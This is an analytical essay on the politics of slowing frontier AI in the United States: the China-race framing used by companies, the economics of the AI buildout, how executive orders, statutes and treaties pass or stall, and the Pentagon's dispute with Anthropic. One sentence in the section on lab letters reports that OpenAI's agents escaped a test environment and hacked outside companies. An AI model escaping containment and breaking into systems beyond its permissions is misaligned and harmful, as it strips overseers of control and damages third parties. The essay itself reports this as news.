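Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how companies promoted the idea of an AI race with China. In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an AI "Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. When California considered a bill in 2024 to require safety tests for powerful models, Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to the White House on its 2025 AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and linked it to every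 proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

Companies have used the US rivalry with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, so that the United States stays ahead. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided and says America wins when the world uses American technology. Each company favors a policy that it says would help beat China and that also suits its business or established outlook.

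The claim that China is racing to build AI may be true even if it serves the companies that make it. Companies were also not its only source. American worries began with a plan the Chinese government published in 2017, and defence officials took up the idea of a race early. Transformer shows that companies pressed the argument on officials, but it is harder to show that officials would have thought differently without them. Transformer also discloses a conflict of interest. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supported two think tanks that appear to have influenced the Biden administration's policy on China, so a funder of AI safety work also helped spread the idea.

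The argument that a slowdown would mean losing to China matters because it turns a loss for AI companies into a loss for the nation. A senator may not care much if OpenAI's investors lose money, but any senator could defend voting no to avoid losing to China. The argument works best against a slowdown by the United States alone. Against a joint deal, opponents would also have to argue that China would cheat. Talk of a race may also make such a deal harder to reach. The White House's 2025 plan opened by declaring a race for global dominance. When it was published, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that it undercut people in China who were arguing for safeguards.

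### What a slowdown would put at risk

Governments sometimes defer to an industry without any lobbying, because voters punish them when investment and employment fall. The political scientist Charles Lindblom made this argument about business in general in *Politics and Markets* (1977). How strongly it applies to AI depends largely on how much of the economy now relies on the AI boom.

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that five technology companies raised their combined capital spending from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, and were on course to exceed $800 billion in 2026. The paper projects $10.3 trillion of AI investment in the United States from 2025 to 2032. That would average about 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the country devoted to its railway or electrification booms.

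But the American economy gains much less from this than the totals suggest. In November 2026 the economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) finds that building data centres has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imported equipment. The accompanying rise in share prices has had at least as large an effect, since people who feel richer spend more. Together the two have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

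The model is roughly symmetrical, so if the building stopped and the share gains vanished, the economy would lose about as much as it had gained, only faster. In a labour force of around 170 million, 0.3 points is about half a million jobs. A president would notice that, but countries get through far worse downturns. The Federal Reserve could also offset some of the loss. Furman points out that AI spending has added to demand in an economy that was already running hot, which has pushed up interest rates and held back housing, so the end of the boom would leave room to cut rates. He presents the result as the output of one model and leaves out any productivity gains, which seem to be small so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds little effect on productivity or employment and reports that most firms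 use AI lightly or not at all.

Furman's estimate also suggests that a drastic slowdown could start to hurt before it took effect. Share prices reflect what investors expect AI companies to earn years from now, and a drastic slowdown would cut those expectations. Investors could therefore sell as soon as a deal looked likely, before any government had inspected a data centre, and the leaders negotiating it would see the losses the same day. A milder law would probably do less damage. Plan A might too, because it lets companies keep building data centres and selling AI below the ceiling, though investors would still have to give up hope of superintelligence in the 2030s.

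The economy is also likely to become more dependent on AI. The largest technology companies can no longer pay for AI infrastructure from their own earnings, so they increasingly rely on leases, private credit and joint ventures. Van Nieuwerburgh describes how banks, property trusts and infrastructure funds now carry part of the risk, which would give each of them a reason to oppose a slowdown. If his projection is right, a government that waited until 2029 would face a larger and better-connected group that stood to lose money than one that acted in 2026.

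### Companies that ask for limits

In the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other developers asked the US government to back international work on technical and regulatory ways to "deliberately pace" AI development as it becomes automated. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter as a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

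Senior as well as junior staff signed the letter, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic (Willison, 2026). According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, The Information reported that both companies had endorsed the letter. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Altman said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

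In September Amodei publicly called for a slowdown, and other company heads, including Altman, backed the call. By then a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had warned that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a current Anthropic employee, agreed and put the chance of human extinction above 10%. Politicians have reason to listen to such insiders because they know the technology and often own shares that would lose value in a slowdown.

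### Capture or a common problem

Critics on both the right and the left doubted the company leaders' motives. Their main accusation was regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Carney (2026), a conservative columnist at the Washington Examiner, argued in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that the big companies had no need to capture the rules because they had originated them. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told the New York Post that companies benefit from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". A large company can spread the cost of tests and paperwork over billions in revenue, while a start-up might be unable to afford them.

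Writing from the left in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest that the real reason OpenAI and Anthropic favour an agreed slowdown may be money. The companies burn through cash to keep up with each other, and a slowdown would let both spend less. Wimbish and Dayen also object to a self-regulatory standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reportedly setting up, which they see as a step towards a cartel.

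The companies' defenders can reply that firms in a race may all want a limit that none of them can adopt alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. For example, two companies might each score 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows down, it scores 0 and its rival scores 4. Each company scores higher by racing whatever the other does, so both race and score 1. A law that binds both would raise their scores to 3. A company in this position can sincerely ask for the law while it continues to race, because slowing down alone would lower its score.

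The dilemma makes motives hard to judge from behaviour, because a cynical company would also race while asking for rules. Anthropic's own waiting period, much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone, is consistent with either sincere or cynical motives. The rules a company requests are better evidence. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Amodei's plan does neither. Leading the Future does want to override state laws, and its donors include the president of a company whose chief executive backed the call to slow down. Anthropic's $40 million is also a lot to spend on faking concern, though it would be a small price for handicapping competitors if it had that effect.

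So the strong version of the capture charge, that the safety talk is only a cover, does not fit the evidence well. A weaker version is harder to dismiss. Leaders can believe AI is dangerous and still prefer whichever way of reducing the danger burdens their own company least. Legislators can address this without deciding whether Amodei is sincere. They can check whether a proposed rule would burden newcomers more than the companies that asked for it, and change it if so.

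A law might pass more easily if its supporters have different motives. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because the bans brought them customers. Politicians could cite the Baptists in public and count on the bootleggers for support. An AI law backed by both worried researchers and profit-minded companies would have a similar advantage, but the companies would support it only as long as it suited them.

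Company leaders have so far supported pacing, which falls short of a drastic slowdown, and Amodei rejects a pause. A ceiling that held for a decade would also remove much of what their investors paid for. Companies that trail the leaders might like a ceiling better, since it would stop the leaders from pulling away. The prisoner's dilemma applies to companies that would be better off if everyone slowed down. Nvidia would not be, because it sells chips to all the competing developers, and neither would the funds and banks that finance data centres. Even if every frontier developer asked for a drastic slowdown, the government would still have to overrule the businesses that profit from the race.

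## How a restriction becomes law in the United States

To overrule those businesses, the US government would need a legal basis. The president can order restrictions under powers Congress has already granted, Congress can pass a new law, or the president can sign a treaty and ask the Senate to approve it. Each route has its own veto points, the stages or offices where someone can block a measure.

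### Orders, statutes and treaties

A president can sign an executive order in a day, without a vote. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require AI companies to report their largest training runs to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later.

An order to stop all AI training would probably face a court challenge. In 1952 the Supreme Court took less than two months to end President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills, which Congress had not authorised. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it ruled that agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic importance. A company could cite both cases against the order, and would have a fair chance of winning unless Congress had clearly authorised a halt.

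A statute needs a majority in the House, the president's signature and, in practice, 60 of the 100 senators. As Mesa explains in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, the filibuster lets 41 senators block most bills by refusing to end debate. Party leaders also decide which bills come to a vote. Passing a statute usually takes many months, but statutes tend to last because a repeal faces the same obstacles.

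A president who opposes a law can decline to enforce it. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or lose the US market, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. Trump then put off enforcing it for a year. A law that merely allowed an agency to limit AI training would be even easier to neutralise, since the president could appoint officials who chose not to use the power.

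A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all of them attend. The House doesn't vote on treaties. But a deal like Plan A would give officials new powers over private companies, and Congress would probably have to grant those by statute, which would have to pass the House and could be filibustered in the Senate. The Senate took eight months to approve the New START nuclear treaty of 2010 and more than four years to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. A later president could also withdraw, as presidents have from several arms-control treaties.

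Congress can approve an international agreement by joint resolution, as it did in 1972 for the first US–Soviet limits on nuclear missiles. That would take 60 votes in the Senate instead of the 67 needed for a treaty.

| | Executive order | Statute | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can block it** | The president; courts | House and Senate leaders; 41 senators; the president; courts | The president; 34 senators; anyone who can block the statute that carries it out |
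| **Time needed** | Days | Usually months or years | Months or years after the negotiations end |
| **How a successor could undo it** | Revoke it in a day | Win a repeal, or decline to enforce it | Withdraw |

A president who wanted a slowdown would probably start with an executive order, because it is quick, and then ask Congress for a statute. An order alone would be a poor basis for Plan A, since China would know that the next president could cancel it.

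### What stopped limits in September 2026

On September 13, 2026, Trump responded to the AI company leaders' call for a slowdown. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and said of the rivalry with China, "Whoever wins AI wins." David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to slow down on their own if they were worried.

House Speaker Mike Johnson gave much the same answer on two television programmes that day. He opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said the companies were responsible for making their products safe, according to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*. Kevin Hassett, speaking for the administration on Fox, said it was studying a kill switch but would like the private sector to run any slowdown. None of them addressed the prisoner's dilemma behind the companies' request.

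Trump's refusal was enough to close two routes. Nobody else could issue an executive order, and nobody else could negotiate a treaty with China.

In the House, Johnson's control of the schedule stopped even mild bills. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the floor by September 17. One measure would have required developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits. The House was due to leave that week until early November. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards.

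Republican leaders did find time that week for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which had cleared its committee 52–0, as Saunders notes. It concerns who pays for the power lines and substations that large data centres need. Even this bill would only require regulators to consider charging the data centres for them.

In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed party leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a narrower bill that would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. Neither bill became law. No limit on frontier AI got far enough to face a filibuster or a veto, though Trump's known opposition probably discouraged some legislators from trying.

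Johnson had said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution". No plan for a slowdown had majority support, so he had a point. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators. Other Democrats proposed a select committee or federal safety reviews. But disagreement about a ban does not explain why the bill on audits and incident reports never got a vote.

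The month ended with the voluntary White House accord. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump then set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

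On December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Control standards and board reviews are due in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). These dates show that the administration can get safety commitments from companies quickly when it wants them, but none of these commitments limits how fast AI improves.

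### Three bills, and one that could limit growth

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, from July, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). It would have regulated these models without banning them, whereas MIRI would ban training above one-hundredth of that threshold.

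Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. However, requiring approval for release would do little to slow research, because a company could keep using an unreleased model to build a better one.

Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would let a regulator limit the growth of AI capabilities. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The regulator could require companies to "specify ... and adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in ...", or on the inputs to development. It could also require meaningful human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues believe this power would let it ban fully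 automated AI research.

Such explicit wording would help the agency in court, because the Supreme Court demands clear permission. But the draft allows limits without requiring them, and it has companies specify the bounds. How much it slowed AI would therefore depend on whether the agency imposed limits and rejected lenient bounds.

The draft would also be slow to take effect. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill was signed. If Trump signed it in July 2027, they would start in January 2029, the month his term ends.

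### The votes from January 2027

The November elections gave Democrats a 56–44 majority in the next Senate, counting the independents who caucus with them. Skinner (2026), in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, counts at least 259 House seats for them as of December 2, with one recount and two runoffs to come. The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat votes yes.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
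|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259–262 | None |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Approve a treaty | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259–262 | 28–31 of about 175 |

After the elections, a Democratic speaker will control the House schedule, which removes the veto point that held up the House bills in September. The filibuster remains, as does Trump's veto, which lasts until January 2029. Democrats could abolish the filibuster by a simple majority, but Chuck Schumer, whom they re-elected as leader on December 1, has not said whether he would support that. Abolishing it would make little difference to an AI bill that Trump opposed, because overriding his veto would take a quarter of the Senate's Republicans and about a sixth of the House's.

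Some Democrats may also vote no. Some of the new senators are moderates from Republican-leaning states, and the party was divided in September about how far to go. If six of the 56 opposed a bill, its sponsors would need ten Republicans instead of four to end a filibuster.

Some Republican votes might be available for safety rules. Hawley has investigated AI's "existential risk". LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Thune and fellow Republican Ted Cruz were both negotiating with Klobuchar in September. Hawley, Thune and Cruz would be three of the four Republicans needed to end a filibuster, but Thune and Cruz were discussing a much weaker bill than the SAFE draft. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, said in September that "we must slow down development". His loss to Abdul El-Sayed gave the seat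 to a stronger supporter of limits but removed a possible Republican ally.

In the House, Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three current proposals. She argued for the SAFE draft by saying that companies should show "they've done their homework" before wide release (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Nathaniel Moran of Texas co-wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to throttle or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin backed an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan. Even if all five Republicans supported a strong bill and returned in January, overriding a veto would take more than 20 other Republicans.

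Republicans who want safeguards do not necessarily want a slowdown. Moran argues that his party should offer safeguards that still let America move fast. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, asked in September for a much bigger federal role but ruled out a moratorium. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, went further and joined Sanders in urging the government to slow the AI race, as Oliphant (2026) reports in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*. Bannon is not in Congress, but his support could make it safer for Republican members to take the same position.

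A drastic slowdown by statute is therefore very unlikely before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind. If he did, many Republicans would probably follow, and the 60 Senate votes might not be hard to find. Otherwise supporters would have to wait for the next president, who takes office in 2029, the same year the United States and China sign their deal in Plan A.

### How state laws put pressure on Congress

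States can pass AI laws without federal approval, which gives companies a reason to want federal legislation. A company that faces different rules in California, New York and Illinois may accept one national law if it replaces them. Legislators call this federal override of state law preemption, and Republicans have made it one of their conditions for support. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to back an AI bill that overrode state laws before he persuaded Trahan.

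Their June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, large developers would have had to plan for risks before releasing new models and report serious incidents, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Trahan faced considerable pushback over the override. By December, none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws, and Obernolte was no longer formally on Trahan's bill. Dropping the override may have lost his support, but Maloy praised the SAFE draft partly because it lets Utah set its own safeguards.

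A broader attempt to override state laws had already failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Administration officials had supported the ban. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

On December 7, 2026, California legislators introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). An ordinary California bill needs only simple majorities in both chambers and the governor's signature, so the state could adopt such a limit while Congress remained deadlocked. Companies might move the affected research to another state. They would also have a strong reason to ask Congress to override the state law, and Democrats could demand federal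 limits in exchange.

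## Whether a government would act in the common interest

Any limit on frontier AI needs a leader who wants it. A president can sign an order, press Congress for votes or negotiate with China, but can also refuse, as Trump did in September. Many slowdown plans ignore that choice and set out what a government should do as if it were one person who wants what is good for everyone.

### Where Plan A assumes good government

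Plan A openly assumes that one government, that of the United States, would act in the common interest. Astral Codex Ten explains that the scenario's United States is "wise and foresightful by narrative fiat", while other countries follow their own incentives and try to thwart America when that benefits them. The AI Futures Project therefore worked hard to explain why China would accept a deal, but did not have to explain why an American president would offer one, because the scenario includes a "wise statesman president" who does.

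The assumption that the government acts in the common interest matters even more after the agreement is signed. American officials have to decide how fast to raise the ceiling on AI, judge which training methods are too dangerous, and stop raising the ceiling in the late 2030s. In the scenario, they make only good choices and never change a safety decision to help a friendly company or win an election.

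In its defence, the AI Futures Project says it meant Plan A as a recommendation, though it also thinks the plan is plausible enough to aim for. Mowshowitz reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Axios it is still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that will probably not listen. Astral Codex Ten adds that the plan is meant as a minimum standard, so that when a politician proposes banning data centres or scrapping safety rules, voters can ask whether the result would be as good as Plan A.

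This is a fair defence of the plan as advice, since it would be odd to advise a president while assuming the president will ignore the advice. It is a weaker defence of the plan's design, because powers that work well under a wise government might do harm under an ordinary one, and they would outlast the president who asked for them. Richard Ngo, who critiqued drafts of the plan, also objected that readers struggle to tell its goals from the details included for realism.

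The AI Futures Project acknowledges this gap in a follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026), which describes US governance as further outside the group's expertise than other parts of the plan. The group expects industry to put "tens of trillions of dollars of economic pressure" on governments to avoid regulation, while the public puts immense pressure on them to regulate. It asks others to work out how American politics would respond.

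### What a leader stands to gain

Public choice theory, which James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), treats politicians as people with goals of their own, much like buyers and sellers in a market. It does not assume that a government is wise. Politicians want to be re-elected, to keep allies happy and to be remembered well, and they adopt a good policy when it serves those goals.

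Selectorate theory, from *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, adds that a leader's policies depend on how many supporters the leader needs. A dictator with $1 billion to spend can buy 1,000 generals and officials for $1 million each. A president who needs 50 million voters could give each of them only $20, and would do better to spend the money on something they all share, such as clean water. Lowering the risk of catastrophe also benefits everyone, so the theory implies that elected leaders have more reason than dictators to do it. But voters have to notice the benefit and credit the leader for it, and few Americans based their votes on AI in 2026.

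A simple condition captures the problem. A leader backs a limit on AI when

Δp × V_L > C_L

Here Δp is how much the leader believes the limit would reduce the risk of catastrophe, V_L is the leader's personal stake in avoiding a catastrophe, and C_L is the political loss the leader would suffer from the limit. The public gains from the limit when Δp × V_S > C_S, where V_S and C_S are the stake and the loss for society as a whole.

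A hypothetical example shows how much the two conditions can differ. Suppose a slowdown would cut the risk of a catastrophe over the next ten years by two percentage points. If the lives of 300 million Americans are valued at $10 million each, the total is $3,000 trillion, and the reduction in risk is worth $60 trillion to the public. If the slowdown costs $10 trillion in lost growth, the public benefit is six times the cost.

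Money is a poor measure of what a leader wants, so elections are a better unit for the leader's gains and losses. If a leader would mind a catastrophe ten times as much as losing the next election, then reducing the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points is worth 0.2 elections to the leader. If the slowdown that achieves this also lowers the leader's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, the leader loses 0.3 elections and therefore refuses.

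| Invented figures | Cost of the limit | Benefit if risk falls by 2 points | Benefit if risk falls by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | $10 trillion | $60 trillion (gains) | $150 trillion (gains) |
| A leader who counts all ten years | 0.3 elections | 0.2 elections (refuses) | 0.5 elections (accepts) |
| A leader who counts only the next two years | 0.3 elections | 0.04 elections (refuses) | 0.1 elections (refuses) |

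The public benefits if the limit cuts the risk by more than a third of a percentage point, but the leader in the second row wants a cut of more than three points. This leader would therefore reject many limits that would benefit the public.

Short terms in office widen the gap. The third row assumes that the drop in risk is spread evenly over the decade and that the leader cares only about what happens before leaving office in two years. Such a leader ignores four-fifths of the benefit, while share prices fall and donors get angry immediately. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) documents a real case of this. American voters rewarded presidents' parties for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, even though each dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

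A second-term president does not face re-election, which should lower C_L, though the president may still care about the party and about money after leaving office. Trump cannot run again but still refused a slowdown. His comments about the warnings suggest he thinks either that Δp is close to zero or that losing to China is the bigger danger.

### Leaders would die too

A selfish leader might still choose restraint. Leaders can shield themselves from many of the harms they allow, such as bad schools or polluted water, but not from human extinction. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that restraint can be in a government's own interest when the danger is high enough, because winning the race to superintelligence may be fatal. In the table, the leader who counts all ten years accepts the limit once it cuts the risk by five points, without caring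 any more about other people than before.

A government could support a slowdown without being benevolent, but only if its leaders believe the danger is real. Carlsmith acknowledges that a leader who doesn't believe this may race ahead whatever anyone else does. Better evidence could change such a leader's mind, but it would probably take a lot.

A second difficulty is that a government that fears AI because of its power may want to own it for the same reason. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post asked why a government that took superintelligence seriously would leave it with private companies. The reader cited the Defense Production Act and past nationalisations as precedents, and thought that voters who dislike AI companies would prefer a takeover to a complicated treaty. A president who seized the companies could slow them down, but could also use them to race.

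### What else the powers could do

A leader's political cost can also be negative, meaning that the leader gains from a slowdown. Control over AI might help a president reward friends, watch opponents or build weapons. Such a president could want the powers a slowdown would bring without believing that AI is dangerous, since the condition holds even when Δp is zero. Critics of Plan A therefore worry about how a government would use these powers if the plan succeeded, as well as about the plan failing.

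*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique published soon after the plan, finds that the plan gives a great deal of detail about monitoring compute and almost none about how the United States and China would decide what it may be used for. In one episode of the plan's scenario, a Chinese company in 2031 makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too. More generally, countries ban whatever most of them think is unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

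The critique objects that countries sign agreements to avoid contests of strength. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a procedure for settling disputes that is supposed to keep a country from winning just because it is stronger. Without a procedure, a government could call a rival's method unsafe because it was promising, and nobody could show that the government had broken the rules. Stronger countries would also tend to get their way even when they were wrong.

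Kokotajlo's group replied that it had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. In its view, open research and case-by-case bargaining would still improve on today's race. That may be true, but both governments would have to accept a large new vulnerability before knowing how disagreements would be settled. The critic doubts that the lack of a tie-breaking rule is an accident, since any rule that suited Washington would probably not suit Beijing.

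Privacy is a more immediate problem for ordinary people. Inspectors would read data-centre traffic through optical taps, and by the 2030s a large part of economic and political life might pass through those data centres. According to the critique, Plan A would let consumers use AI with no stored record on the equivalent of at most 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. It would allow up to 100 million with a weaker privacy guarantee and 100 billion with none, so about one-millionth of the total would be fully private. Kokotajlo's group answered that the plan would still work with a much larger private share.

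The technologist Ramez Naam, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks these controls violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and bar unreasonable searches. He grants that the plan's intent is anti-authoritarian. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, from *Astral Codex Ten*, responds by citing a Washington insider's complaint that people in Silicon Valley mistook ordinary regulation for something only a world dictatorship could enforce.

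Both have a point, because some of the powers are much more intrusive than others. Chip purchases are large and come from a few suppliers, and a government can count chips without reading anyone's messages. But Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to be sure that nobody anywhere is secretly improving AI algorithms "extremely scary", much more so than controls on compute. MIRI's draft would restrict some AI research, so it would face this problem.

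### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government used a national security power against an American AI company that had refused its terms. The dispute gives some idea of how officials might treat a developer that resisted them, although it was not about a slowdown.

Anthropic sold its model, Claude, for military use but barred it from "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused on February 26. Five days later Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

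The government argued that an army cannot depend on a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. Officials noted that Anthropic could change Claude's safeguards and weights, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote kill switch. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) was the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the appeals court. AFPI's Joel Thayer said that a company could decline the military's business but could not keep "a private veto over lawful operations", and that people who answer to voters should set the terms of war.

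That is a strong argument about who should command an army, but a weaker one for labelling Anthropic a security risk. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude without the label. In May, Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that officials were still trying to adopt Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time, for cyber defence while they defended the label in court. The uses Anthropic had ruled out could also do harm. The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) told the appeals court that AI applied to the government's huge stores of personal data could chill speech and enable discriminatory profiling, and that existing law did too little to prevent this.

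The Pentagon had issued two designations under two laws, and the courts split. On August 27 a federal judge in California set one aside, finding that it punished Anthropic for its speech. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and its case rested largely on distrust of the company. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority read the second law as covering anyone who could manipulate a product so that it stopped working, whatever their motive. It held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

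Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at sabotage and deception and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. *Lawfare*'s Samuel Morse thinks it probably will, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

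The outcome of the dispute depended heavily on the wording of a statute, since the same facts did not meet a narrow definition of risk but did meet a broad one. Amodei's own plan would let the government block a training run that posed an "unacceptable risk", and a hostile administration could stretch that phrase too unless Congress defined it tightly. Anthropic also waited nearly six months for the California judgment. A frontier developer denied a training permit for that long could fall behind its rivals before a court decided whether the refusal was lawful.

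The dispute makes it hard to safely assume that a US government would use slowdown powers wisely, though it does not prove that one would abuse them. The dispute involved one administration and one company, the government had a real military concern, and a court struck down one of the designations.

### Inspectors and regulators

Mutual inspection would prevent some abuses much better than others. Chinese auditors in American data centres would make a weapons project there difficult to hide, and they would have strong reason to report it. A defender of the plan argued that openness would also help prevent "AI-assisted executive power grabs", because citizens and other governments could see what was happening.

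Chinese auditors would have much less reason to object if Washington read Americans' conversations with AI, because Beijing might want the same freedom at home. A commenter on the critique argued more generally that for every plan that spreads power widely, there is a nearly identical plan that keeps it with the governments in charge, and that those governments would prefer. For example, they could adopt Plan A without the privacy rules.

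Domestic institutions would have to protect against abuses of power at home. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The White House was soon reviewing a similar idea. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They would let industry pay for shared testing tools, but not for deciding what counts as safe. Separate public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. Companies would commit money and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either, and conflict-of-interest rules would discourage evaluators from treating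 the job as a route into the companies they test.

Other designs try to protect a regulator from politicians. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes a commission whose members serve staggered terms and on which neither party can hold more than a bare majority. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes regulatory powers that cover only a handful of developers and expire after nine years unless Congress renews them. An expiry date limits how long anyone can abuse the powers, but opponents of a slowdown can wait for them to lapse.

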